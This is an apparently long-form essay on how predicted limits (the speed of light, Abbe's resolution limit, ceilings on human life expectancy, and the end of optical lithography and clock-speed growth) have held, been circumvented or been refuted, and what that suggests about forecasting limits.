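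Albert Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity implies that no signal can outrun light in a vacuum. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres from CERN to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso in Italy had arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. That would make them faster than light by about one part in 40,000. Neutrinos from a star that exploded some 168,000 light years away had already provided evidence against this. They reached Earth in 1987 within hours of the star's light, but with OPERA's speed advantage they would have arrived about four years before it. The comparison was not conclusive, because those neutrinos had much lower energies. In early 2012 the OPERA team found a badly connected optical cable in its timing system. Another experiment in the same laboratory measured no early arrival, and by that summer OPERA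 had withdrawn the claim.

Under Landauer's bound, erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. Erasure takes a memory from two possible states to one, and the surroundings must absorb the entropy it loses. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives the value at room temperature as 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules and notes that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012. Commercial chips have never come near the bound. A 100-watt chip with a billion gates, running at 3 billion cycles a second, uses about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per gate per cycle, more than ten thousand times as much. The bound has stood since 1961, but few engineers have had any reason to try to beat it, whereas people would have profited from beating Carnot's limit for two centuries.

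Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem doesn't depend on physics, so better hardware can't overturn it. If a program H could always tell whether any given program would stop, a programmer could write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to predict whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. When D runs on its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

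### Breaks that came to nothing

A list of broken limits compiled from the newspapers of October 2011 would have included the speed of light. Claims that a limit has been broken make the news immediately, while corrections come later and get less attention.

In July 2023 a group in South Korea claimed that LK-99, a lead-based mineral containing copper, conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Within weeks other laboratories had traced the sharp fall in its resistance to an impurity, copper sulphide, and its partial levitation to ordinary magnetism. Pure crystals of LK-99 were insulators. No known law forbids a room-temperature superconductor, so a success would have set a record without overturning any physics.

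The EmDrive challenged a law more directly. Its inventor, Roger Shawyer, said that a closed metal cavity filled with microwaves would push itself along without expelling anything, which conservation of momentum rules out. A NASA team published measurements of a tiny thrust in 2016. In 2021 a group in Dresden reported that the apparent thrust came from the apparatus warming up and vanished when they mounted the device differently.

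### What counts as broken

Well-informed accounts disagree about whether Abbe's limit fell. Physics Today states that it "still holds" and that the prizewinners got around it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2014* (2014) states that the resolution limit from Abbe's criterion "has been removed". The Academy's announcement, *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2014* (2014), credits the winners with having "circumvented" a "presumed limitation".

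The formulas show why all of these are defensible. In modern notation, Abbe's smallest distance is

*d* = λ / (2*n* sin α),

where λ is the wavelength, *n* the refractive index of the medium and α half the angle over which the lens collects light. For STED it becomes

*d* = λ / (2*n* sin α × √(1 + *I*/*I*s)),

where *I* is the peak intensity of the second beam and *I*s is an intensity characteristic of the dye. With the second beam off, this is Abbe's formula. At 24 times *I*s the detail is five times finer, at 99 times it is ten times finer, and in principle there is no floor. Yet neither laser beam ever focuses more tightly than Abbe allowed. Hell told Wang (2022), in *Light People*, that his discovery concerned the energy states of the fluorescent molecules and left the propagation of light alone.

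Abbe also made three separate claims, of which only his formula still holds. The second, his figure of half a wavelength, rested on the belief that even a lens immersed in liquid could not do materially better than the best conceivable lens in air, for which *n* sin α is 1. According to Markov, modern lenses reach 1.4, which makes the limit about 29 per cent finer than half a wavelength, even without fluorescence. The third was a forecast in his chapter of an 1878 report on scientific instruments, *Bericht über die wissenschaftlichen Apparate auf der Londoner internationalen Ausstellung* (Abbe, Kronecker and colleagues). He expected lenses to go on improving, but thought that attempts with fundamentally different aims would keep failing against barriers set by the nature of things. Hell's work refuted this forecast.

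The other cases divide in a similar way, including some where the limit held. A fuel cell makes electricity without a heat engine, so Carnot's bound does not apply to it, but it has its own limit, about 83 per cent for hydrogen at room temperature. Markov describes "highly exotic" superconducting circuits that avoid erasing information and dissipate less than Landauer's bound, though they apparently fail to scale. Software tools can prove that many real programs stop, which is often all engineers need.

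| Limit | Does the law or estimate hold? | Have people reached the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Abbe's formula, 1873 | Yes | Yes |
| Scherzer's theorem, 1936 | Yes | Yes |
| Two-dimensional crystals, 1930s | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb on flight, 1903 | No | Yes |
| Carnot's bound, 1824 | Yes | In part |
| Speed of light, 1905 | Yes | No |
| Landauer's bound, 1961 | Yes | In part |
| Halting problem, 1936 | Yes | In part |

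Of the eight limits, one was broken if we count laws that failed, but four were if we count goals that were reached, or seven if we include partial successes. A single author can count both ways. Markov lists Abbe's limit as fundamental, but also describes how chip-makers print features smaller than the wavelength seems to allow, and then remarks that "some limits are formulated to be broken!"

Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines shows why it can be hard to decide which limits fell. Carnot argued for it within the caloric theory, which physicists later abandoned. If a limit counts as broken whenever the law first offered in its support proves false, Carnot's was broken around 1850, although no heat engine has ever exceeded it. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) rebuilt the argument on the rule that heat does not flow from cold to hot by itself. Refuting the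 original argument for a limit therefore does not show that the limit is gone, because a better argument may support the same bound.

People who cite broken limits in arguments about AI usually care about the right-hand column, since they want to know whether a machine will do some task by any method. But the entries in that column depend on how broadly someone defines the goal. For example, "seeing detail in a living cell" allows many more methods than "focusing a beam of light more tightly".

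### Wrong, but justified at the time

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked readers of the forum LessWrong for pessimistic claims by scientists that were wrong but justified when they were made. *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (Yudkowsky, 2013) began as a correction about Enrico Fermi, who had put the chance of nuclear weapons at only 10 per cent. Yudkowsky now thought that estimate might have been reasonable, because every practical route to a bomb may have depended on the Earth's supply of the uncommon isotope uranium-235. Offhand he could think of only one other good example, Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Sun was around sixty million years old, which Kelvin had reasoned out carefully without being able to know about nuclear reactions.

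The request covered only cases where the argument for possibility was weaker than the argument against, given the knowledge of the time and after a full exchange of points and counterpoints. Yudkowsky preferred claims about technology and proposed not counting a prediction of impossibility as an error if the technology took more than about seventy years to arrive.

Readers offered about a dozen examples and disputed most of them. One proposed graphene, but another answered that Landau had been entirely right about free-standing sheets, and that overlooking the option of putting the sheet on a backing "was not justifiable at all". Some readers thought Comte's remark about the composition of the stars was a blunder, but one defended it because Anders Ångström found only in the 1850s that elements emit and absorb light at characteristic wavelengths. The astronomer Arthur Eddington refused to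 believe that a heavy enough star would collapse without limit, but the reader who brought him up conceded that the mathematics had supported his opponent, Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar. Early astronomers saw no shift in the stars over the year, which was a good argument that the Earth stood still. They had underestimated how far away the stars are, but their claim was hardly about technology. Readers discussing Thomas Malthus ended up arguing about whether innovation or falling birth rates had proved him wrong.

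So the search produced few clear cases. Perhaps careful pessimistic claims are seldom wrong. If so, the quality of an argument for a limit should count for much more than the record of limit claims in general. We can't tell from the thread, because Yudkowsky asked only for errors.

The seventy-year rule is useful because someone who plans a career around a limit that lasts seventy years has not made a mistake, but applying it again requires deciding what the claim was. If Abbe's claim was about light microscopes, it passes the rule. The Royal Swedish Academy's background paper dates the first large improvement to 1992, when Betzig and a colleague reached about 20 nanometres by shining light through a tiny aperture held almost against the specimen. That was 119 years after Abbe's paper, and STED images took 126. But Abbe wrote that *no* microscope could do it, and Ernst Ruska's electron microscope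 did in 1933, after 60 years, so on that reading he was wrong. Hell (2014), in *Nanoscopy with Focused Light*, also credits the limit to Émile Verdet in 1869, which moves the starting date back four years but changes neither result.

Scherzer's limit lasted 61 years, so it counts as an error under Yudkowsky's cutoff of "say, seventy years". The error is hard to identify, since Scherzer published the way around his own theorem after 11 years. The funding agencies' judgment that correction was fruitless is a better candidate, and it failed much sooner. Landau's 1937 paper on crystals preceded graphene by 67 years. Yudkowsky's cutoff was only a suggestion, and a cutoff of sixty years would count neither Scherzer nor Landau as wrong.

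The rule also treats recent claims unevenly. A limit proposed in 1990 can already be counted as wrong, but it can't be counted as right until 2060.

### Mechanisms and rates

Each of the three circumvented limits held only under certain conditions, and those conditions suggested how to get around it. Scherzer found a way around his limit by going through the assumptions of his theorem one at a time, which anyone who meets a new limit can also do. *The Origins of Ploem's Filter Cube*, a history of fluorescence microscopy, quotes an early hint of the route past Abbe's limit, Hermann von Helmholtz's 1872 remark that microscopic objects would be easier to discern if they gave off light themselves.

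For electron lenses, finding a way around the limit took less time than making it work. Builders needed another fifty years to make microscopes steady enough and to measure the remaining errors accurately enough. Belief in a limit can add to the delay. Funders rejected Hell's first applications, and he told Wang that reputable journals would not publish his papers. Few people test a limit that everyone accepts, so it lasts partly because people believe in it.

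Getting past one limit also tends to expose another. Microscopists who got past Abbe's limit ran into Scherzer's, and once engineers had corrected the aberrations that Scherzer described, smaller ones began to matter. Hawkes (2014), in *Future directions in high-resolution electron microscopy*, reports that one new instrument performed worse than its predecessor after its builders added a further corrector. The cause was magnetic noise from weak thermal currents in the metal column, which nobody had previously identified as an obstacle.

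These cases don't show how often scientific limits fall. One reader told Yudkowsky to look through old journals and note "the zillions of amazing breakthroughs that did not pan out". Histories of broken limits leave out nearly all of those failures. Rose's history is unusual because it includes four separate projects between 1948 and 1982 that never improved on the best uncorrected microscope. If the Volkswagen Foundation had rejected the fifth project, Scherzer's theorem might have stood for many more years, and few people outside electron optics would have heard of it.

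## Predicted ceilings on human life expectancy

Demographers have predicted ceilings on human life expectancy since the 1920s, and two demographers later collected these predictions. Such a collection can include ceilings that held, unlike a list of famous cases. To make it complete, the compilers must search for predictions regardless of whether the ceilings held, and they must judge every ceiling by the same test.

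Life expectancy here means the average age at which newborns would die if the current year's death rates never changed. If death rates keep falling, today's babies will live longer, on average, than this figure suggests.

### Ceilings from 1928 to 1990

*Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) compares the published ceilings with the highest national life expectancy for women in each year. This record rose from a little more than 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan in 2002. A straight line fits the 160 years very closely (*r*² = 0.992), rising by 0.243 years, or about three months, per calendar year. The men's record rose a little more slowly, by 0.222 years per calendar year.

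The earliest ceiling they discuss is from 1928, when Louis Dublin, an American insurance statistician, estimated the lowest death rate each age group could reach with existing knowledge and no radical innovations. These rates gave a life expectancy of 64.75 years, at a time when Americans could expect about 57. Dublin had no figures for New Zealand, where non-Māori women had already passed his limit without any of the innovations he excluded. Their life expectancy was 65.93 years in 1921, and in August 1927 an Auckland newspaper printed a rounded figure of 65 for the country's women, in an item preserved by Papers Past as *A Long-Lived People*.

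In 1980 the physician James Fries proposed a ceiling of 85 years on life expectancy in the United States. He took the trends in average expected age at death for newborns and for people who had already reached various later ages, and extended each in a straight line. The newborns' average was lower but rising fastest, so the lines met at about 85 years, around 2045. Wilmoth, in *In Search of Limits*, asks why the lines should run straight until they meet and then suddenly go flat, when they could just as well curve towards each other without ever touching. Fries later raised his estimate to 90, in *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011*.

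In 1990, the public-health researcher S. Jay Olshansky and two colleagues calculated how far death rates would have to fall for life expectancy to reach various high values, and judged which reductions were plausible. They concluded that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 further years without a major breakthrough in controlling ageing itself. Japanese women passed that figure in 1996.

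Oeppen and Vaupel report that the ceilings published from Dublin's in 1928 to Olshansky's in 1990 were exceeded, on average, five years after publication. Record life expectancy rises by 0.243 years per year, or only about 1.2 years in that time. So experts estimating the ultimate limit for human populations typically put it about a year above what women in one country had already achieved, partly because they looked mainly at their own countries. Dublin's ceiling was nearly eight years above American life expectancy, which must have seemed generous.

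### Which ceilings could enter the list

Oeppen and Vaupel do not explain in the article how they searched for predicted ceilings. Their list was not limited to broken ceilings, since it includes some that life expectancy had not yet passed. But a demographer who predicted in 1950 that life expectancy would never pass 110 would have been right so far, and a search for people who thought a limit was near might have missed that prediction.

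The claims also overlap. In their chapter for the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's *Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting* (2006), Oeppen and Vaupel name the people and bodies who believed in a limit. Dublin, Fries, Olshansky and the French demographer Jean Bourgeois-Pichat each appear at least twice, and the United Nations five times. Oeppen and Vaupel complain that belief in a limit survives through "mutual citations", which would make some of the failures repeats of the same one.

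The five-year average is also too short, because it covers only ceilings that had been broken by 2002. Fries's ceiling of 85 was 22 years old by then, but it could not have contributed to the average because the record was still "almost 85". By the time *The Great Debate on the Outlook for Human Longevity* (Siegel, 2005) appeared, Japanese women's life expectancy had reached 85.

The choice of test matters even more. Fries was writing about the United States, where life expectancy for both sexes was still only about 79 years four decades later, so his ceiling has not been broken there. Dublin's figure came from American tables, and Siegel's data show that Americans passed it between 1940 and 1950, 12 to 22 years after he published it. Oeppen and Vaupel's stricter test is fair to anyone who claims a biological limit, because one healthy population is enough to refute such a claim, but it is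 unfair to someone who was forecasting a single country. Anyone who applies the five-year average to AI would need to know which kind of claim they were dealing with.

None of this rescues the ceilings as a group. Official forecasters who assumed that gains would soon fade made the same mistake, and with more serious consequences, since governments plan pensions around their figures. In 1997 the official Japanese forecast for 2050 was 82.95 years for men and women together. Japan had already reached 84.5 by about 2020, according to Spijker, Kashnitsky and colleagues, in *Will half of the 2000 birth cohort reach 100?*

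### The line bends

Oeppen and Vaupel also argued that if life expectancy were close to a maximum, the record should be rising more slowly, but its rise had not slowed. They therefore thought the record might reach 100 in about six decades.

Vallin and Meslé (2009), in *The Segmented Trend Line of Highest Life Expectancies*, re-examined the data, extended them to cover 1750 to 2005, and found several lines with different slopes where Oeppen and Vaupel had drawn one. Each slope corresponded to a different advance in health. According to a later summary at N-IUSSP, a population research site, record life expectancy rose by a little over one month a year up to the 1880s, while people were bringing hunger and the great epidemics under control. It rose by four months a year from 1885 to 1960, after Louis Pasteur's work on germs. Since then it has risen by about two and a half months a year, with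 most of the gains coming from treating and preventing heart disease.

These rates are compatible with the straight line. Over the years from 1840 to 2000, the slow, fast and middling periods average out to about 0.24 years per year, almost exactly Oeppen and Vaupel's slope, and any series that rises steadily for 160 years can easily produce a high *r*². By this account, the rise in the record had already been slowing for four decades when Oeppen and Vaupel reported no slowdown.

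Some of the early data were also doubtful. Norway's registration of deaths was incomplete between 1840 and 1860. The non-Māori New Zealanders who held the record for much of the period up to 1925 were a small population of immigrants, who tended to be healthier and better off than most. Their women had exceeded Dublin's ceiling before he published it, so a list that left out doubtful data would probably show the ceiling being exceeded somewhat later.

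Spijker and colleagues removed the doubtful data, started in 1870, and carried the women's record forward to 2019:

| Period | Gain in record life expectancy per year |
|---|---|
| 1870–1960 | 0.31 years |
| 1960–2009 | 0.23 years |
| 2009–2019 | 0.15 years |

Had the earlier trend continued, life expectancy for Japanese women would have reached 90 by 2019, but it was about 87. If the latest rate continued, record life expectancy would reach 100 shortly after 2100, about forty years later than Oeppen and Vaupel suggested. The latest rate is estimated from only ten years of data, and Spijker and colleagues call their extrapolation debatable. They also find no evidence that the record has reached a limit.

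A slowdown like this hardly shows up in a count of broken ceilings. Suppose a demographer announces a ceiling 1.2 years above the record. Life expectancy would pass it in five years at the old pace and in eight at the pace of 2009 to 2019. The count goes up by one in both cases, although life expectancy is rising about 40 per cent more slowly in the second. A field can therefore break every ceiling that experts set for it and still slow down a great deal, because almost any progress will break a low enough ceiling.

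Life expectancy passed Olshansky's 1990 ceiling after six years, but he told TIME (2024) that his group had also predicted that the rise would begin to slow early in the twenty-first century. He seems to have been right about the slowing, though by Vallin and Meslé's figures it started well before he predicted.

In a 2024 analysis of long-lived populations from 1990 to 2019, Olshansky and his colleagues found that gains in life expectancy were slowing. They judged radical life extension implausible this century unless medicine can slow ageing itself, an exception Olshansky had also made in 1990. According to the German magazine sportärztezeitung, they think that at most 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100. Oeppen and Vaupel thought in 2006 that half the girls then being born in countries such as France and Japan might reach that age, which nobody can check until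 about 2106.

### What the optimists replied

The usual explanation for the slowdown is that preventing child deaths adds many years to average life expectancy, but that gain can be made only once. By 2002, Vaupel's side had pointed out that most of the gain in the leading countries since 1950 came from longer survival after 65. A Japanese woman of 65 could expect 13 more years in 1950 and 22 more by about 2000, and her chance of living to 100 had risen from less than one in 1,000 to one in 20.

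They also rejected Olshansky's claim that each further year of life expectancy requires a larger reduction in death rates than the last. They argued that in countries where people already live long, if death rates at every age fall by a steady *N* per cent a year, life expectancy rises steadily by about *N* years per decade. This is because an adult's risk of death goes up by roughly 9 per cent with each year of age. Reducing the risk by 1 per cent therefore gives people the death rate of someone about a tenth of a year younger, and ten such reductions in a decade add up to about a year.

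This is a good argument against a ceiling, but it doesn't guarantee that life expectancy will keep rising at the same pace. By the same rule, death rates must fall by about 2.4 per cent a year for record life expectancy to follow the old line, and the pace of 2009 to 2019 corresponds to a fall of about 1.5 per cent a year. Since few people in rich countries now die young, a return to that line depends mostly on how fast death rates fall among older people.

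A 2025 study in the journal PNAS predicts that death rates will not fall fast enough for any cohort born between 1939 and 2000 to live to 100 on average. José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas forecast *cohort* life expectancy in 23 rich countries, which is the average lifespan of people born in a given year, based on the death rates they experience as they age. The Max Planck Society summarised the work in *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* (2025). Between the cohorts of 1900 and 1938, life expectancy rose from 62 to about 80 years, or by five and a half months with each year of birth. For those born from 1939 to 2000, the forecast gain is only two and a half to three and a half months. If the earlier pace had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average.

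Andrade and his co-authors used six forecasting methods, which put the slowdown at between 37 and 52 per cent. All six project from past death rates and cannot account for a new kind of treatment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The paper's stronger argument is that gains would still fall short of the earlier pace even if survival among adults and the old improved twice as fast as forecast. But most of the people in the study are still alive, so their lifespans are censored, and infant deaths fell unusually fast in the earlier period used for comparison.

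Vaupel founded the institute in Rostock where Andrade works. Spijker and colleagues note that he and two others were still arguing in 2021 that most children born this millennium would reach 100. The forecasts for the United States are easier to test. Siegel describes one camp that expected life expectancy in industrial countries to reach 100 by 2060, and another that expected no more than 85 in the United States by then. American life expectancy was 76.9 years in 2000 and about 79 two decades later. At that rate it would be close to 85 in 2060 and far below 100, so the cautious forecasters may well be right this time, although they were wrong about many earlier ceilings.

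### The longest life

People often confuse a limit on *average* life with a limit on how long any individual can live. Life expectancy could keep rising towards a fixed maximum age as fewer people die early. Wilmoth points out that death rates at each age might also have a lowest possible level, which would limit life expectancy without setting a maximum age. He finds it hard to believe that someone could live to a certain age but not one day longer.

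Jeanne Calment died in France on 4 August 1997 at the age of 122, still the verified record. In 2016 Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg claimed in *Nature* that the human lifespan had nevertheless reached its limit, at around 115 years. The New York Times (2016) describes their evidence. The fastest-growing age group among French women was 85-year-olds in the 1920s and 102-year-olds by the 1990s, but then the shift towards older groups stalled. The three also plotted the age of the oldest person to die each year, using a database of 534 very old people. That age rose from 111 in 1968 to about 115 in the 1990s, then levelled off. Vijg treated Calment as an outlier and said it would take 10,000 worlds like ours to produce one person who lived to 125.

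Olshansky found the study compelling. Vaupel called it a travesty and argued that it had not used the most powerful statistical methods available. *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, a reanalysis using another set of records, finds a statistically significant fall in the highest age at death after 1995 (*p* = 0.03), but the significance disappears when Calment is excluded (*p* = 0.9). Because she died near the start of the period, the highest ages appeared to decline after her death. The ages of the second-oldest person to die each year, the third-oldest and so on had all been rising. Taken literally, the limit of 115, like Dublin's, was already false when it was proposed, and Kane Tanaka of Japan later exceeded it too, dying in 2022 at 119.

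Other statisticians looked at the chance of dying at extreme ages. It climbs steeply through adult life, but Siegel cites an estimate that it is about 52 per cent a year at 110 and stays just below that level until 114. If it remains at one half, one in 4,096 people who reach 110 will live to 122, one in about 33,000 to 125, and one in about 262,000 to 128. No age is impossible on this assumption, but the number of people who reach 110 has to double for the expected record to rise by about one year. The record can therefore stand for a very long time even if there is no limit on lifespan.

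In 2017, Rootzén and Zholud found no support in the data for a finite limit, but thought it unlikely that anyone would live past 128 in the following 25 years. *Human mortality at extreme age* (2020) also finds an upper bound below 130 unlikely. The data at these ages are too sparse to rule out a somewhat higher limit. Vaupel, who had spent decades attacking predicted limits, co-wrote the 2018 paper *The human longevity record may hold for decades*, and Calment's record has now stood for 29 years.

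## Predicted ends of progress in chip-making

Engineers have been predicting limits to progress in chip-making for about fifty years. Many of these predictions came from short formulas, so we can check afterwards which number was wrong. That is much harder with a demographer's judgment about plausible death rates.

### Printing circuits with light

Chip-makers print circuits by photolithography. A machine called an aligner shines light through a mask (a template of the circuit) onto a silicon wafer coated with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. The resist that remains after washing forms the pattern, and chip-makers repeat the process for each layer of the chip. Finer patterns make circuits faster, cooler and cheaper. In the late 1960s an aligner cost a few thousand dollars and printed lines 10 to 15 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). By the early 1990s aligners cost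 two or three million dollars and printed lines well under a micron wide.

Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, a working paper that a journal published the next year, reports that experts had been confidently predicting the end of optical lithography since 1977. Rebecca Henderson, then at MIT, had interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and collected data on every aligner project from 1962 to 1986. The experts' predictions started from the formula for the finest line that an aligner can print:

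*R* = *k*₁ × λ / NA.

λ is the wavelength, as in Abbe's formula for microscopes, and NA, the numerical aperture, is his *n* sin α. A wider lens has a larger NA. The process factor *k*₁ covers nearly everything else, including the resist, the mask and how tightly the factory controls production.

In the late 1970s aligners used light of 436 nanometres, or 0.436 microns. Engineers took NA to be about 0.167 and *k*₁ to be about 1, which gives lines of 2.6 microns. They thought it would be difficult to use wavelengths below about 240 nanometres, so they expected optical lithography to stop at 0.240 / 0.167, or 1.4 microns. X-rays or electron beams would take over within a decade or so. (Henderson calls the 240-nanometre light the "i-line", but engineers use that name for light of 365 nanometres, which would have put the limit at 2.2 microns.)

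The limit then moved repeatedly:

| When engineers held it | Limit of optical lithography | When production passed it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1977 | 1.4 microns | Mid-1980s |
| 1980s, with larger lenses | 0.9 microns | About 1989 |
| About 1990, with shorter wavelengths as well | 0.5 microns | About 1995 |
| 1994 | 0.2 microns | About 1999 |
| 1995 | 0.18 microns | About 2001 |

The last row comes from Gordon Moore, who told a conference of lithographers in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) that he saw no way for conventional optics to get past 0.18 microns. He admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level", but thought the materials posed fundamental problems this time, since almost everything absorbs light of such short wavelengths.

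### What the engineers held fixed

The figure of 0.167 for the lens looks like a property of glass, but it came largely from a rule of thumb about factories. A wafer is never perfectly flat, so the image has to stay sharp for some distance above and below the intended plane. This distance, the depth of focus, is

*D* = *k*₂ × λ / NA²,

with *k*₂ equal to 0.5. A larger lens therefore prints finer lines but loses depth of focus even faster. Around 1980 chip-makers wanted *D* to be at least three times *R*. With *k*₁ equal to 1, that means 0.5λ / NA² must be at least 3λ / NA, so NA can be at most 1/6, or 0.167. The wavelength cancels out, so a change of light source would not have helped.

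Chip-makers then learned to hold their wafers and machines steady enough to work with a ratio of one to one. By the same calculation, this allows an NA of 0.5 and triples the resolution without changing the light.

Two other assumptions supported the figure. The aligners that dominated the market in the late 1970s focused light with mirrors, which are hard to push beyond an NA of 0.167. Machines using glass lenses had gone on sale in 1978, but until 1980 it was unclear whether many factories would buy them. Engineers also believed lens-making was a mature science. Nikon and Canon entered the business in the early 1980s and made a series of advances in lens design that took their Western rivals years to learn. Meanwhile, better resists and tighter control brought *k*₁ down from 1.0 to 0.8 in production and about 0.5 in the laboratory.

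The experts had treated NA and *k*₁ as constants and allowed only the wavelength to vary. Henderson attributes this to years of improving one design in small steps, not to carelessness. Over that time, they had come to treat the current performance of lenses, resists and customers as if physics had fixed it. She concludes that any prediction of a technology's limits from its internal logic is likely to be "fundamentally misleading".

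That is a strong conclusion to draw from one technology, especially one she studied because its old age was, in her subtitle's words, "unexpectedly long". But she also makes a point that applies to limits that held. If X-ray machines had replaced optical ones on schedule, historians could have explained the change with the same formula. The limit would have seemed to follow directly from the wavelength of light, and nobody would have had a reason to find out that the formula's other two terms could change.

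### The successors

Because people believed in the limit, they spent heavily on replacements. Companies began investing in X-ray and electron-beam lithography before 1970, and IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-rays by 1994. A trade magazine called X-ray lithography "Optical's Heir" in 1982. Engineers had designed the first X-ray aligners to print lines of 1 to 1.5 microns, but optical machines kept improving, and by 1994 a replacement had to print lines of about 0.1 micron. X-ray masks were a particular problem because they had to carry the pattern at full size. An optical aligner shrinks the image about fivefold, so its mask can be five times the size of the circuit.

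*Limits of Lithography* (2001), an abstract from Bell Labs, notes that none of the proposed successors had displaced optical printing, largely because another small improvement to the old method had always been cheaper than switching. The spending on X-ray lithography was still reasonable, since a company that thought its main process might be about to reach its limit had good reason to fund an alternative.

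After 1994 engineers changed all three terms again. The wavelength fell to 248 nanometres and then to 193. The next step was to be 157 nanometres, with new lenses made of calcium fluoride. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), a set of slides on the industry's official roadmap, lists the yield, cost and quality of calcium fluoride among the problems still to solve. Engineers dropped the plan after they found that putting water between the lens and the wafer could raise NA above 1 with the existing 193-nanometre light.

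Software helped lower *k*₁. If the blurring is predictable, engineers can distort the mask so that the blurred image comes out in the right shape. For evenly spaced lines printed in one exposure, *k*₁ can't go below 0.25, and with an NA of 1.4 this puts the limit for 193-nanometre light at about 34 nanometres. Chip-makers printed finer patterns by splitting each one over several exposures. Markov reports that by 2014 they were using the same light for the "14-nanometre" generation of chips (by then, the names of generations no longer matched any dimension on the chip).

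Chipmakers began using extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, in mass production in 2019. It needs mirrors and a vacuum because, as Moore had warned, nearly everything absorbs it. Researchers used to call it soft X-ray, so one could say either that the predicted successor to optical lithography arrived about four decades after the first confident prediction, or that optical lithography has still not been replaced.

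### The voltage that stopped falling

During the same decades chip-makers relied on a second regularity, which did end. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltages in the same proportion, the power used by each square millimetre of the chip stays the same. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives the arithmetic. The power per unit area is the number of gates (the chip's basic switching circuits) in that area, times the capacitance of each gate (the charge it stores per volt), times the clock rate, times the square of the voltage. One generation of chips typically shrinks every length by a factor of 1.4:

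| | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gates per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance per gate | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Clock rate | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | ÷ 2 | unchanged |
| Power per unit area | unchanged | × 2 |

If the voltage stays fixed, a chip produces 32 times as much heat per square millimetre after five generations, unless designers slow the clock or leave parts of the chip switched off.

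The supply voltage stopped falling because a transistor is an imperfect switch. It turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, but a little current leaks through below the threshold because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier. The number that cross depends on the barrier's height relative to the thermal voltage, *kT*/*q*, where *q* is the charge of an electron. At room temperature the thermal voltage is about 26 millivolts, however small the transistor is. Leakage therefore rises exponentially as the threshold is lowered, by a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts in an ideal transistor. If designers lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold, the transistor becomes slow.

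Horowitz, Alon and colleagues reported in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that supply voltage had scaled slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre generation of about 2001. They pointed out that Dennard had noted the problem in his 1974 paper, so this correct claim about a limit was on record for three decades before it started to matter.

Chips were also running hot by then because designers had been doubling the clock rate in each generation, while smaller transistors alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.4. They got the rest mainly by having the chip do less work in each clock cycle. As a result, power density rose about thirtyfold between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, and chips could tolerate little additional heat when the voltage stopped falling.

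Shape of Code's *dennard scaling a necessary condition for moores law* (2026) describes a second obstacle, the insulating layer under the gate, which leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. Chip-makers got around this problem in 2007 by switching to materials such as hafnium oxide, which work in a thicker layer. The supply voltage remained close to one volt.

### Forecasts of 20 gigahertz

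In 1989 Intel predicted that its processors would run at more than 250 megahertz in 2000. They reached 1.5 gigahertz, six times as fast. Gelsinger (2001) described this underestimate in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* and predicted that in 2010 a processor would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 gigahertz and perform a trillion operations a second.

The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reports a warning from Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's architecture chief, that chips on their current path would be as hot as nuclear reactors by the end of the decade. In the same talk, he said that power would rule out "business as usual". He expected designers to deal with the problem, as they had dealt with earlier ones.

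The industry's 2001 roadmap was more cautious, and Kahng warned in his slides that the clock rate could no longer double with every generation. The roadmap still projected 6.7 gigahertz for 2007, 11.5 for 2010 and 28.8 for 2016. As with the lithography forecasts, we can see what was wrong, in this case the assumed voltages. The supply voltage of fast processors was supposed to fall from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 in 2016, and the threshold voltage from 190 millivolts to 3, far below the thermal voltage. The planners accepted a thousandfold rise in leakage to reach these voltages.

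Clock speeds stopped rising rapidly in 2004. In May, Intel scrapped its next processor, Tejas, in favour of chips with two processing cores. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* links the decision to power problems in the new 90-nanometre process. In October, Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz chip. Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* reports that this left 3.8 gigahertz as Intel's top speed, after clock speeds had risen more than 750-fold in 25 years. The Register (2004) thought Intel would probably pass 4 gigahertz in 2006, but most processors stayed between 3 and 4 gigahertz for the next decade. In 2024, Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts. At the earlier rate, clock speeds would have risen about 200-fold between 2004 and 2024.

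ITRS's *System Drivers* (2009) records that the roadmap's compilers also reset the clock rate in 2007, to 4.7 gigahertz with growth of at most a quarter per generation, because cooling costs had fixed a processor's power at about 120 watts. It also explains the appeal of several cores. Power is proportional to the clock rate times the square of the voltage, so two cores at half the speed and half the voltage do the same work as one for a quarter of the power. Some of the saving remains when the voltage can't fall by half.

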